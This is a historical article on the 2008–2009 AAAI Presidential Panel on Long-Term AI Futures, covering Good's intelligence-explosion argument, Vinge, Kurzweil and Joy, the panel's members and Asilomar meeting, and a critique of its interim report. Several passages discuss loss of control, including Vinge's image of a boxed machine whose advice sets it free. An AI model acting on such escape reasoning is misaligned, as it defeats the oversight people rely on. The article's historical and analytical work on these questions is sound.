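# The 2008–2009 AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures

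## The ideas the panel was asked to judge

The AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures was a group of 25 artificial-intelligence researchers who in 2008 and 2009 assessed the long-term effects of their field, including the prediction that machines would one day improve themselves beyond human control. Its co-chairs, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Bart Selman of Cornell University, reported in August 2009 that the members were on the whole skeptical of that prediction. People on both sides of the later argument about AI risk have cited the panel. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) named it as the origin of AI100, a Stanford study meant to assess AI for a century.

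AAAI, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, is a scientific society of AI researchers. It holds conferences, publishes their proceedings and a magazine, and gives awards. AAAI lists earlier reports for policymakers, including a 1994 report to ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, and a 1995 report on the role of intelligent systems in the national information infrastructure. In 2008 it gave the panel a more unusual task, which was to consider whether computers might reach or surpass "human-level" abilities and to respond to fears that people would lose control of them. AAAI named a statistician, a science-fiction writer and the movies as sources of those fears.

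### What AI could do in 2008

AI systems in 2008 were useful, but each did one kind of thing. In a comment on the 2012 reprint of Horvitz and Selman's *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, the AI researcher Itamar Arel recalled that programs played chess at grandmaster level and robots could drive a car, but a machine with human-level intelligence remained, in his words, an unfulfilled dream. The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) opened with a robot from the Silicon Valley company Willow Garage that could open doors and find an electrical outlet to recharge itself. The same article described a program of Horvitz's that asked patients about their symptoms by voice and, through a face on the screen, told a mother it was sorry to hear that her child had diarrhea.

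Machines were poor at interpreting input from cameras and microphones, so people had to give them much of their information about the world in structured form. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years after the panel, Selman described a change of mood among AI researchers and said the main reason was that machine perception was "finally" starting to work.

Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, wrote that AI scientists openly called the pace of their progress somewhat disappointing, given the hopes of earlier years. They did see real-world applications arriving faster, and toolkits that gave AI methods to developers outside research. Still, people who had watched decades of slow progress had some reason to doubt that runaway progress would follow, though their experience was much weaker evidence about AI's pace after 2008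 than about its pace up to then.

### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The prediction was by then more than forty years old. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on German codes in the Second World War, published an early version in a collection of scientific speculations. Good (1962) reasoned that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build one with that of a baby at many times the cost, and one with that of the baby Newton for a little more money. They could then teach the machine how it worked and ask it for a bigger and cheaper design.

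Three years later Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument its best-known form. Laid out in steps, it runs:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine, meaning one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine can therefore design better machines than people can. Since people designed it, it can design a machine better than itself.
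4. Each machine in turn does what it can do, and designs a better successor.

Conclusion: a run of ever more intelligent machines follows and leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good called that run an intelligence explosion. He thought it more likely than not that the first such machine would exist before the end of the twentieth century, and he guessed that it would contain vast artificial neural circuitry.

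Good left part of step 3 and all of step 4 unstated, and the philosopher David Chalmers filled them in in *The Singularity* (2010). He reasoned that a machine better at design than any person can design a better machine than the best one people could design. If people designed that first machine, it can therefore design one better than itself.

Step 4 needs more support than it seems to, because every machine might improve on its predecessor while the improvements shrink. If one generation gains 10 percent, the next 5 percent, the next 2.5 percent and so on, the machines will keep improving but never get more than about 21 percent beyond where they started. An explosion requires the gains to hold up, and the steps above give no reason to expect that. MIRI discussed this problem in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which made a case for worry in about 2010.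 More capable AIs would do better AI research, but they would also use up the easy improvements. MIRI still expected fast progress, partly because plenty of spare hardware might be available by the time someone wrote the right software. This argument is about likelihood and is much looser than Good's.

The steps also assume that intelligence is a quantity. Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), complained after a talk by Chalmers that Chalmers would not define his main terms. Chalmers did define them in the paper, but he also granted there that the argument as stated makes no sense if no single property deserves the name "intelligence", or if nobody can compare that property between systems. He assumed a measure for the time being and promised to consider a version of the argument without one.

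People often pair Good's argument with a different one about speed, which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff published in 1985 and a teenage Eliezer Yudkowsky condensed in 1996. Suppose that computers double in speed for every two years that their designers work, and that the designers are human-level machines running on those same computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, after which the speed would be infinite. Chalmers noted that physics rules this out, but he saw no reason to think that human brains run anywhere near the physical limit. The two arguments are independent, since machines could become faster without becoming cleverer, or the reverse.

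Good wanted an intelligence explosion. He opened his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He called that machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Chalmers's quotation of the passage ends just before this condition.

### Vinge, Kurzweil and Joy

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science-fiction writer, quoted Good, including his condition, but did not believe that anyone could meet it. At a NASA-sponsored symposium, he presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), which predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He said he would be surprised to see it before 2005 or after 2030, basing these dates on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He called the event the Singularity, a word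 he had first used this way a decade earlier, because he thought existing models of the world would stop working at that point. He said science-fiction writers had run into this problem first, finding that the harder they tried to extrapolate, the sooner they reached something they could not imagine.

Vinge also thought that AI was only one possible route to superhuman intelligence. Large computer networks might "wake up", people might become superhuman through close links with computers, or biologists might find ways to improve the brain.

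Vinge doubted that either of two obvious safeguards would meet Good's condition. The first was to lock the machine up and only take its advice. Vinge asked his audience to imagine being shut in a house by jailers who thought a million times more slowly than their prisoners. Over years of their own time, he argued, the prisoners would surely come up with helpful advice that happened to set them free. The second safeguard was to build rules into the machine, like the Laws of Robotics in Isaac Asimov's stories. Vinge expected that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able than an unrestricted rival, and that competition would favor the rival. For the same reason, he thought a law against such machines would only ensure that somebody else got them first.

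Vinge allowed that the Singularity might never happen. He described a 1992 workshop at which some participants estimated that the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's raw computing power. Others suspected that single neurons do far more computation than most scientists believe, in which case the gap might be a factor of ten billion. If they were right, he said, hardware progress might level off.

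The inventor Ray Kurzweil saw the same prospect as good news. His popular book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) brought Vinge's word to a much wider public and predicted human-level AI by 2030. According to Chalmers, Kurzweil based that date on estimates of when engineers could imitate a whole human brain in a computer, and most neuroscientists thought such estimates too optimistic. The New York Times summed up the promise as huge advances in life extension and wealth creation. Horvitz and Selman named Kurzweil as an example of the utopian view of AI.

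By then "singularity" had several meanings. Yudkowsky distinguished three in 2007: accelerating technological change, which he associated with Kurzweil; Vinge's idea of a horizon beyond which nobody can predict the future; and Good's intelligence explosion. The word mostly refers to the predicted moment after which smarter-than-human machines change the world too fast to foresee, but a skeptic who rejects "the singularity" may have any of these meanings in mind.

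Kurzweil's hopes had meanwhile alarmed Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. When they met in 1998, Joy got a partial preprint of an earlier Kurzweil book, which described people gaining near immortality by merging with robots. He felt sure that Kurzweil was understating the dangers. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for *Wired* magazine, Joy (2000) argued that an intelligent robot might be possible by 2030 and that robots able to make evolved copies of themselves would be a small step further. He grouped robotics with genetic engineering and nanotechnology because the products of all three could replicate. Unlike a bomb, which goes off once, a replicator multiplies, and individuals or small groups might be able to build one from knowledge alone.

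Joy, like Vinge, based his date on a forecast about hardware. He expected machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. He admitted that he had never felt, in his own work, that he was designing an intelligent machine. Chalmers took the singularity seriously, but he thought hardware was the wrong thing to extrapolate, because the bottleneck was software and nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. The disappointed AI researchers of 2008 would probably have agreed with him about that.

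### Three separate claims

What reached the panel under these names was a bundle of three claims, and each can be true or false without settling the others.

One idea is that human-level AI is possible, meaning a system as capable as a person across many domains. Chalmers defended it with a short argument: the brain is a machine, people will eventually be able to emulate that machine, and the emulation would be an AI. Some philosophers reject this. John Searle, for instance, held that an emulated brain might have no mind. Chalmers answered that behavior is enough for this purpose, because a system that acts intelligently will change the world whether or not it has a mind. He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one-half and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

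A further claim is that such a system would set off an intelligence explosion. Chalmers described three stages: AI at the human level, AI+ that is smarter than the smartest person, and AI++ that is at least as far beyond the smartest person as that person is beyond a mouse. He expected AI within centuries, and each later stage within decades of the one before, unless a disaster, a lack of will or deliberate action prevented it. Somebody can accept human-level AI and still think that progress would be very slow after that, because of the shrinking gains described above. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) also separated the two claims, writing that people may create human-level AI this century and that an explosion may follow.

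Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. An intelligence explosion would not necessarily cause it. Good's docile machine was supposed to prevent it, and MIRI hoped to do so with "Friendly AI", a system that would keep its benevolent goals as it rewrote itself. MIRI feared that a powerful machine designed with less care might use the resources people need to survive for other purposes, even if it did not hate people.

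Loss of control does not require an intelligence explosion either. Joy quoted a passage from Kurzweil's book that was written by Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician who killed three people as the Unabomber. In it, people hand more and more decisions to machines because the machines decide better, until society is so complex and so dependent on them that switching them off would amount to suicide. The machines do not redesign themselves or seize control. The New York Times listed computer worms that nobody could eradicate among the panel's examples, though worms are far from human-level AI.

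AAAI treated these ideas as one when it introduced Good and Vinge under "issues of control", as writers who foresaw an "unstoppable rise" of computer intelligences. Horvitz and Selman reported the panel members' doubts about an intelligence explosion, a singularity and a large-scale loss of control in a single sentence. They did not report any doubt about whether human-level AI was possible.

By 2008 the idea of a singularity had reached working engineers. *The Singularity* (2008), a special report in the leading engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, noted that people called the singularity "the rapture of the geeks". The report included *Singular Simplicity* (Nordmann, 2008), a skeptical article whose subtitle dismissed the story as simple and wrong. The most organized advocates worked at the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky had formed in 2000 to study the risks and opportunities of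 AI. The institute, which later became MIRI, had held a yearly Singularity Summit for technologists and entrepreneurs since 2006. Selman later said that the warnings came from outside AI. A society of the people who built AI systems might well feel obliged to tell the public what it thought of those warnings.

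## How the panel was set up and how it worked

Horvitz commissioned the panel in 2008 as AAAI's president. A year later, he told The New York Times he had felt that AAAI would eventually need to give its own assessment, because of "the rising voice of the technorati" and because intelligent machines worried some people a great deal. He thought something had changed in the previous five to eight years. Technologists were replacing religion, he said, and their ideas reminded him of the Rapture, when some Christians believe God will take the faithful up to heaven.

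Barbara Grosz and Peter Stone, who were both panel members, wrote in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact* (2018) that Horvitz intended a "largely field-internal reflection on the state of AI". This purpose is compatible with answering people who fear AI, but the two call for different people. AI researchers can reflect on their own field without help. Answering people who fear AI requires dealing with their best arguments, and it helps to include someone who believes those arguments.

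### The terms of reference

AAAI put the panel's terms of reference on its website. A blogger signing as JGF copied them into *Imagining the Singularity in 1965* (2009) on 8 August because they were on AAAI's front page and seemed to have no permanent address. By then the panel had met and given a public briefing, but the text was still in the future tense, so AAAI probably wrote it near the start of the study.

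The panel was to consider the nature and timing of possible AI successes, and the challenges and opportunities these would create for society. This included the prospect of computers reaching "human-level" abilities "along a variety of dimensions", or surpassing human intelligence in a variety of ways. That scope is broader than human-level AI. For example, a program that beats everyone at chess and another that reads X-rays better than any doctor would together surpass people in a variety of ways, but neither would be human-level AI.

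AAAI also asked for a "review and response" to concerns about loss of control, and about AI changing the world's foundations more generally. The members were to report on the "myths and potential realities" behind people's anxieties, so AAAI did not assume that the fears were groundless. AAAI attributed the concerns to scientists as well as the lay public, whereas Horvitz and Selman, in the interim report, associated them with lay people, science-fiction writers and futurists.

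Besides control, the panel's terms of reference covered socioeconomic, legal and ethical issues, changes in how people see machine intelligence, and changes in how people and computers relate to each other. The New York Times gave an example of the last, asking what it would be like to relate to a machine as intelligent as your spouse.

The panel's remaining task was to consider whether it was worth writing guidelines for AI research, and policies to "constrain or bias" the behavior of autonomous and semiautonomous systems. AAAI gave Asimov's Laws of Robotics as a fictional example of such rules, but did not ask the panel to draft any. Horvitz told The New York Times that the panel was looking for ways to steer research away from a "technological catastrophe", and the newspaper gave the example of doing some research in a high-security laboratory. Horvitz and Selman did not repeat the laboratory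 idea in the interim report.

The blogger JGF had gathered from the newspaper that the panel was mostly about near-term issues, but found its official mission more ambitious and wrote, "They're taking this seriously."

The panel divided the work among three focus groups. David McAllester chaired "Pace, Concerns, Control, Guidelines", which covered the intelligence explosion and loss of control. Milind Tambe chaired "Potentially Disruptive Advances: Nature and Timing", and David Waltz chaired "Ethical and Legal Challenges". AAAI named only the groups' chairs, so it is unclear which questions the other members worked on.

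By August 2009 all three groups had new names. Waltz's became "Ethical and Legal Issues", a minor change. Horvitz and Selman also called Tambe's group "Shorter-Term Challenges" and dropped the word "Guidelines" from the name of McAllester's. In his later memo on AI100, Horvitz likewise remembered one group as working on the near term. The new names for Tambe's and McAllester's groups matter more than Waltz's, because the interim report has neither a forecast of when AI advances might come nor any guidelines. The members had discussed timing, since at the July briefing they gave dates for human-level AI that ranged from 20 to 1,000 years away.

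### The members

The table lists all 25 members, with their main subjects and the places where they worked in or around 2008.

| Member | Institution | Specialty | Part in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margaret Boden | University of Sussex | Cognitive science, philosophy of AI | |
| Craig Boutilier | University of Toronto | Decisions under uncertainty | |
| Greg Cooper | University of Pittsburgh | Medical informatics, probabilistic reasoning | |
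| Tom Dean | Google | Planning, computational neuroscience | |
| Tom Dietterich | Oregon State University | Machine learning | Spoke at the July briefing |
| Oren Etzioni | University of Washington | Web search, extracting facts from text | Not in the Asilomar photograph |
| Barbara Grosz | Harvard University | Language processing, collaboration | Not in the Asilomar photograph |
| Eric Horvitz | Microsoft Research | Decisions under uncertainty | Co-chair |
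| Toru Ishida | Kyoto University | Multi-agent systems | Not in the Asilomar photograph |
| Sarit Kraus | Bar-Ilan University | Multi-agent systems, negotiation | Not in the Asilomar photograph |
| Alan Mackworth | University of British Columbia | Constraint-based reasoning, robotics | Not in the Asilomar photograph |
| David McAllester | Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago | Machine learning theory, automated reasoning | Chaired the group on pace and control |
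| Sheila McIlraith | University of Toronto | Knowledge representation, planning | |
| Tom Mitchell | Carnegie Mellon University | Machine learning | Spoke at the July briefing |
| Andrew Ng | Stanford University | Machine learning, robotics | |
| David Parkes | Harvard University | Auctions and markets for computer agents | Spoke at the July briefing |
| Edwina Rissland | University of Massachusetts Amherst | AI and law, reasoning from past cases | Spoke at the July briefing |
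| Bart Selman | Cornell University | Automated reasoning | Co-chair |
| Diana Spears | University of Wyoming | Swarm robotics, safe adaptive agents | |
| Peter Stone | University of Texas at Austin | Multi-agent learning, robot soccer | Not in the Asilomar photograph |
| Milind Tambe | University of Southern California | Multi-agent systems, security | Chaired the group on disruptive advances; spoke at the July briefing |
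| Sebastian Thrun | Stanford University | Robotics, self-driving cars | |
| Manuela Veloso | Carnegie Mellon University | Robotics, planning | |
| David Waltz | Columbia University | Machine learning, computer vision | Chaired the group on ethics and law; spoke at the July briefing |
| Michael Wellman | University of Michigan | Computational economics | |

Several members studied multi-agent systems, which are groups of programs or robots that cooperate or compete with each other. Nineteen members worked in the United States, three in Canada, and one each in Britain, Israel and Japan. Nearly all were at universities.

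Horvitz and Selman described them as leading AI researchers, well known for their contributions to theory and practice. Mitchell, for example, had written a standard textbook on machine learning, and Thrun had led the team whose driverless car won a race across the Nevada desert in 2005. None of them had made the intelligence explosion a main subject of research, but hardly any academics had.

### Who was not on the panel

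Accounts differ on whether the panel included only people from computing. Horvitz and Selman called it a group of "thoughtful computer scientists". In the New Scientist article *Smart machines*, Campbell (2009) described a panel of AI scientists, roboticists, and "ethical and legal scholars".

The list of members fits the chairs' description better. Rissland, a computer scientist who studied how lawyers reason from precedent, was the closest to a legal scholar. The closest to an ethicist was Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist. Campbell may have been thinking of these two, or may have assumed that a focus group on ethics and law included ethicists and lawyers. Horvitz and Selman reported that members saw value in "engaging ethicists, psychologists, and legal scholars" in future research, which would be a slightly odd recommendation if several already belonged to the panel. In 2015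 slides introducing Horvitz's AI100 study, Grosz also listed a need for expertise from other disciplines among the panel's findings.

*More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Wallach and Allen, 2009) noted another absence. Some of the scientists at Asilomar had commented on AI's social challenges before, it said, but "interestingly no members of the machine ethics community" were there. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen belonged to that community and had just published a book on how to build machines that make moral decisions, so they had a stake in the complaint. It was still reasonable, because the panel's terms of reference included behavioral rules for autonomous machines, which were exactly what machine ethicists studied.

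The panel had no risk advocates either, meaning people who argued that advanced AI could be catastrophic and that preventive work should begin early. Joy and Vinge were not members, and neither was Yudkowsky or anyone else from the Singularity Institute.

It is less clear whether the panel consulted any of them. Horvitz and Selman wrote that participants reviewed "prior writings and thinking" about an intelligence explosion. They did not mention interviews, invited speakers or outside comments on a draft, and neither did Campbell or The New York Times. The members apparently read at least some of the case for worry, but there is no published sign that they discussed it with anyone making it. Horvitz, at least, knew the older literature. John Markoff, who wrote The New York Times article, explained in a comment on JGF's blog that he had learned about Good's paper from interviewing Horvitz.

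This choice of members is defensible. AAAI is a society of AI researchers, and if Horvitz wanted the field to examine itself, it made sense to ask people in the field. These researchers knew much better than a novelist or a software entrepreneur what their programs could do and why the programs failed. The risk advocates had also published their arguments, so the panel could evaluate those arguments without having the advocates as members.

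But readers can misunderstand a text when no one is there to correct them. Yudkowsky, for instance, might have asked the members which of his three meanings of "singularity" they were rejecting. The members also had much in common, including experience of slow progress and an interest in AI research continuing without restrictions. Selman later recalled a general feeling that the warnings from outside AI were too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". The members may still have been right, but their skepticism is good evidence of what prominent AI researchers believed after some months of thought, and much weaker evidence that anybody had tried hard to defend the other side to them.

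### The Asilomar meeting

The members talked by phone and email for several months before meeting in person, according to Horvitz and Selman. Campbell dated the first calls to mid-2008. In February 2009, the members met privately at the Asilomar conference grounds in Pacific Grove, California.

AAAI dates the meeting to 21–22 February, but The New York Times gives 25 February. AAAI is very probably right, because Campbell wrote that the members met for a weekend. The 21st was a Saturday, and the 25th was a Wednesday.

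AAAI's web page *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* has a group photograph whose caption names 19 attendees. The six panel members missing from it are Etzioni, Grosz, Ishida, Kraus, Mackworth and Stone, three of whom worked outside the United States. One or two of them may have attended and missed the photograph, but the simplest explanation is that they were not there. All three focus-group chairs are in the picture. Grosz and Stone later wrote an account of the panel, and they may have known about the weekend only from colleagues.

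Very little is public about the panel's discussions. Campbell wrote that the members came to debate and seek consensus, but AAAI's web pages on the study offer no program, minutes or votes. Mitchell told The New York Times that he had arrived very optimistic about AI's future and thinking that Joy and Kurzweil were far off in their predictions, but that the meeting made him want to speak out more. He singled out a privacy concern, the vast amounts of data that others were collecting on people's lives, rather than an intelligence explosion.

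### The comparison with 1975

Asilomar was already famous among scientists for a conference on recombinant DNA. In the early 1970s biologists had learned to join DNA from different organisms. Some of them worried that an altered microbe might escape from a laboratory and make people ill, and scientists halted certain experiments. Paul Berg organized the conference, where more than 140 biologists, physicians and lawyers met in February 1975 to work out how to continue. It led to safety guidelines, and the experiments resumed under them.

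Horvitz and Selman wrote that they had picked the site mainly because it was "simply a fabulous place for a reflective meeting", but that they also liked the symbolism. They said they wanted to adopt the idea that scientists have a social responsibility for their work. They also wanted to imitate the 1975 report, which they admired for being crisp and easy for both scientists and the public to digest.

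"However, the symbolism stops there," they continued. The biologists met during a moratorium, whereas nobody had stopped any AI research. The biologists were also dealing with a sudden and fast-developing ability to modify genetic material, while AI had shown "relatively graceful, ongoing progress". The biologists urgently had to decide whether particular experiments were too dangerous to run, but AI researchers in 2009 saw no hazard as immediate. Selman later summarized the mood as favoring careful study, with "no high urgency for immediate action".

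The New York Times had reported a few weeks earlier that AAAI "purposefully evoked" the 1975 conference, and the chairs may have wanted to correct the impression that AI researchers were considering a moratorium of their own. Selman was less careful about the distinction in his slides five years later, which described the Asilomar meeting as modeled on the 1975 conference.

Campbell noted, however, that nobody was growing genetically modified crops in 1975, whereas AI was already in use by 2009. People had robot vacuum cleaners at home, one system helped lifeguards notice drowning swimmers, and a Microsoft program called Clearflow helped drivers choose routes. It is much harder to pause a technology that companies have already sold to the public than for researchers to agree to pause a few experiments in their own laboratories, so the absence of a crisis did not make AI easier to govern in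 every respect.

Perhaps the most important difference is that the biologists at the 1975 conference were examining a danger that biologists had pointed out, and that had led some of them to stop their own work, while the panel was examining a danger pointed out mostly by other people. Horvitz and Selman came close to saying this when they reported that some members saw a "perception of urgency by non-experts", and gave Kurzweil's book and a forthcoming film of it as examples. The people who felt this urgency were apparently not at the 2009 meeting.

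Berg saw a reason to hold such discussions early, even without an emergency. He told The New York Times that scientists should engage the public before alarm and opposition harden. With genetically modified food, he said, the sides had become entrenched and people talked past each other.

### The briefing and the interim report

The panel first presented its work in public on 15 July 2009, at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in Pasadena, California. IJCAI's program entry, *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), lists a one-hour afternoon session. Horvitz and Selman moderated, and the speakers were Dietterich, Mitchell, Parkes, Rissland, Tambe and Waltz. All six speakers are in the Asilomar photograph. Two of the speakers had chaired focus groups, but McAllester, whose group dealt with the intelligence explosion and loss of control, was not listed.

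Eight people had only an hour to present the work of three groups and answer questions about it. AAAI offers the slides from the briefing on its website. Microsoft also lists a file of "highlights" from the study by Horvitz and Selman, titled *Asilomar Study on Long-Term AI Features* (2009), which may be the same slides. "Features" is presumably a slip for "Futures".

The New York Times published its article on 25 July and New Scientist followed two days later, both before the panel had released any written findings. The interim report came out in August. It is a few pages long and contains an overview, a part on each focus group and the explanation of why the chairs chose Asilomar.

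Horvitz and Selman wrote the interim report as the panel's chairs, and the other 23 members did not sign it. The chairs mostly described opinion in general terms, such as "overall skepticism" or "a shared sense", and occasionally attributed a view to "some panelists". They gave no numbers and named no dissenters, so readers cannot tell how many of the 25 members doubted an intelligence explosion or how confident any of them were.

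### The final report that did not appear

These gaps would matter less if the interim report had been a first installment, as the chairs presented it. They wrote that the panel had not yet issued its final report, and The New York Times expected a report before the end of 2009.

The panel almost certainly never published its final report. AAAI's page on the panel, still online in 2026, links to the interim report, the slides from Pasadena and the article in The New York Times, but not to a final report. Horvitz's own website does not list one either. When Grosz and Stone, two former members, wrote about the panel in 2018, they referred readers to AAAI's page for its findings, and they would surely have cited a fuller report if they had known of one. The abstract of the 2012 reprint of Horvitz and Selman's text still described the final report as not yet issued, but that is weak evidence on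 its own because publishers often reprint old sentences without updating them.

Neither AAAI's page nor Horvitz's gives a reason. Grosz and Stone wrote that the panel's findings and the reactions to them led Horvitz to design AI100, so he may have decided that the larger study was a better use of his time than finishing the panel's. But AI100 did not begin until December 2014, so this does not explain the more than five years before then.

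The lack of a final report matters most for the question that had made the panel newsworthy. McAllester's group recommended telling the public why radical outcomes were unlikely, including "the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists in this realm". Horvitz and Selman reported that scientists were comfortable but, apart from remarking on AI's disappointing pace, gave very little of the rationale. A final report would have been the natural place for it.

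## What it concluded about an intelligence explosion and loss of control

The interim report by Horvitz and Selman has 17 sentences on the work of McAllester's group, about half of which describe what people outside the field believed. The chairs thought that the public, science-fiction writers and futurists focused on radical outcomes and overlooked the many opportunities and problems of putting AI to practical use. They placed people who feared a "rise of intelligent machines", a fear they thought popular novels and movies had fueled, at the opposite end from Kurzweil. They wrote that both kinds of prediction frighten people because they involve radical change and often a loss of control over the machines.

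The other sentences contain the findings. Horvitz and Selman did not attribute all of them to the same people.

| The chairs' words for who held the view | The view |
|---|---|
| "The panel of experts" | The radical views of futurists and science-fiction authors deserve skepticism |
| "There was overall skepticism" | An intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and a large-scale loss of control are all doubtful |
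| "There was a shared sense" | More research on understanding and verifying the behavior of complex systems would be valuable |
| "Some panelists" | Researchers should define "intelligence explosion" better and distinguish its possible forms |
| "The group" | People should hear that radical outcomes are unlikely and why scientists are comfortable |

The chairs did not say who felt the "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, but they presumably meant the whole panel, which they had just described as skeptical of radical views. It is less clear whom they meant by "the group." The advice about what to tell the public probably came from McAllester's group, because earlier in the same passage they used "focus group" for his group and "panelists" or "participants" for the members. They did not say whether the rest of the panel endorsed the advice.

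That advice was to reach out to "people and organizations", explain how AI could improve human life, and turn attention to shorter-term problems that somebody could act on. It is slightly at odds with the view of "some panelists" that technical work would improve researchers' understanding of how likely an explosion was and what risks it carried, because the group already wanted to tell people that the likelihood was low. It can be reasonable to call an explosion unlikely and still want to study it, but the public should be told about the research too, and the group's proposed message did not include it.

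### What the members were doubting

Horvitz and Selman described an intelligence explosion as computers beginning to design "computers that are more intelligent than themselves". Some panelists asked for a better definition, and they had good reason, because a single machine that designed a slightly better one would meet this definition even if progress stopped there. The members were probably doubting the long run of improvements that Good described, since that is the version they would have found in the older literature, but the chairs' wording leaves this unclear.

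The panel's skepticism about loss of control applied only to "large-scale" loss. Its examples included computer worms that could not be eradicated, which had arguably reached what The New York Times called a "cockroach" stage of machine intelligence. People have lost control of such a worm in the ordinary sense, because nobody can call it back. The members also wanted research to "minimize unexpected outcomes", so they evidently accepted that people could lose control of particular systems. Horvitz and Selman did not say where large-scale loss begins. It would be odd to call the loss small if a worm shut down hospitals in a dozen countries, even though that would fall far short of the catastrophes in Joy's essay.

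The chairs did not say what time period the skepticism covered either. "Coming singularity" suggests something fairly soon, while the prospect of an intelligence explosion could refer to any time. A member who thought an explosion impossible and a member who expected one in 300 years could both have called themselves skeptical.

Horvitz and Selman used "radical outcomes" to mean both utopia and catastrophe. The group was therefore proposing to tell people that both the disasters and the future Kurzweil promised were unlikely.

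### What the members said in July

Campbell's article in New Scientist gives more detail than the interim report about when the members thought human-level AI might arrive. He reported that at the July briefing they all agreed it is possible in principle, but their estimates ranged from 20 to 1,000 years. They doubted that an intelligence explosion would follow, because they thought no existing project could lead to systems that improve themselves.

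By Campbell's account, none of the panel's members thought human-level AI was impossible, so they needed some reason to doubt an intelligence explosion other than the claim that machines can never think as people do. Lance Fortnow, a theoretical computer scientist who knew several of the members, doubted it for that reason. In *The Singularity* (2009), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, he expected that there would never be a singularity because he believed people have a self-awareness and a kind of reasoning that no computer can have.

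The range of dates, from 20 to 1,000 years after 2009, is so wide that it hardly counts as a forecast. It also gives only the two extremes, so most members could have said 50 years or several centuries. The dates are for human-level AI, not for an intelligence explosion.

The New York Times also reported that the scientists agreed they were a long way from Hal, the computer that takes over a spaceship in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. They "generally discounted" the possibility of "highly centralized superintelligences", which presumably means one system, or a very few, with vast intelligence. If they were right, a single machine is unlikely to take over the world. But people could still gradually become dependent on machines, as in the passage that Joy quoted, without any single system being especially powerful.

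The scientists also discounted the idea that intelligence might arise spontaneously from the internet, which was one of Vinge's routes to superhuman intelligence. The newspaper did not give their reasons. Horvitz and Selman reported no opinion on the routes that start from people rather than machines.

### Putting the reasons together

No member published a full argument for the panel's skepticism, and outsiders later complained about that. The reasons that did become public fit together roughly as follows:

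1. AI has advanced more slowly than its own researchers hoped.
2. No existing project could lead to a system that improves itself.
3. An intelligence explosion requires such a system.
4. An explosion is therefore a long way off, if it ever comes.
5. People are likely to lose control of AI on a large scale only if there is an explosion.

Conclusion: an intelligence explosion and a large-scale loss of control are both unlikely.

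This is a reconstruction, and some members may have had better reasons that nobody wrote down. The first two steps support the fourth fairly well. If a field has repeatedly failed to meet its own expectations, and nobody in it is building anything like a self-improving machine, a runaway process within a few years would be surprising.

The conclusion goes further, because something can be a long way off and still be likely. A crude estimate using Laplace's rule of succession illustrates the difference. If an event has not happened in *n* years, the rule puts the chance that it will happen in the next *m* years at *m* / (*n* + *m* + 1). AI research was about 50 years old in 2009, so the rule puts the chance of human-level AI at 20/71, or about 28 percent, within the next 20 years, and 50/101, or about 50 percent, within the next 50.

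Those numbers are not reliable forecasts, because the rule gives the same answer for anything that people have failed to do in 50 years, however hard it is. The members also knew far more about AI than the rule takes into account, and they may have had good reasons for much lower numbers. But a record of failure, which is the only evidence the rule uses, does not by itself make success unlikely over the long periods that the panel was supposed to consider. The members also needed to address how hard the remaining problems were.

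They cited the absence of any suitable project as evidence. This evidence is useful if experts can recognize which projects might lead to a breakthrough, and AI researchers had recently been poor at this. In slides from about five years after the panel, Selman discussed the success of deep neural networks, which are programs loosely inspired by the connections between brain cells. The main ideas dated from the mid-1980s, but the networks needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data to work well. Selman noted that people had not predicted this advance and that many AI researchers had moved away from neural networks. So an important project already existed in 2009, and most of the field had underestimated it.

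This example has limits, since a network that recognizes faces does not redesign itself. It shows only that an expert's opinion of what existing work could lead to was less reliable than it sounded. In 2016, Horvitz listed "Be ready for jump in ML [machine learning] competency" among the panel's shorter-term findings. If Horvitz remembered correctly, at least some members had considered the possibility of sudden progress. The interim report contains no similar finding and describes AI's progress as "relatively graceful".

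Arel thought that the disappointment had shaped the panel's views. Commenting on the 2012 reprint of Horvitz and Selman's text, he called the text a solid reflection of the field's frustration at not having had its "much-anticipated AI breakthrough". Without one, he wrote, people inevitably fall back on a narrow idea of what AI systems are. He thought a breakthrough might well come fairly soon, and he named deep learning as one product of the brain research he found most promising. He warned that simply dismissing the more dramatic scenarios might prove a historical mistake.

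The fifth step, about loss of control, is the weakest. People could lose control of AI without an intelligence explosion, as Joy's essay had already suggested. Alon Halevy, a computer scientist at the University of Washington who was not on the panel, gave an argument for being relaxed about control that does not depend on this step. He said that making a system "reasonably intelligent" was enormously challenging, and that making it friendly would be relatively easy. But the difficulty of making a machine intelligent is not evidence that making it safe is easy. Engineers will know more about such systems when they are close to building one, but both problems might be hard, in which case it would help to have started early on safety.

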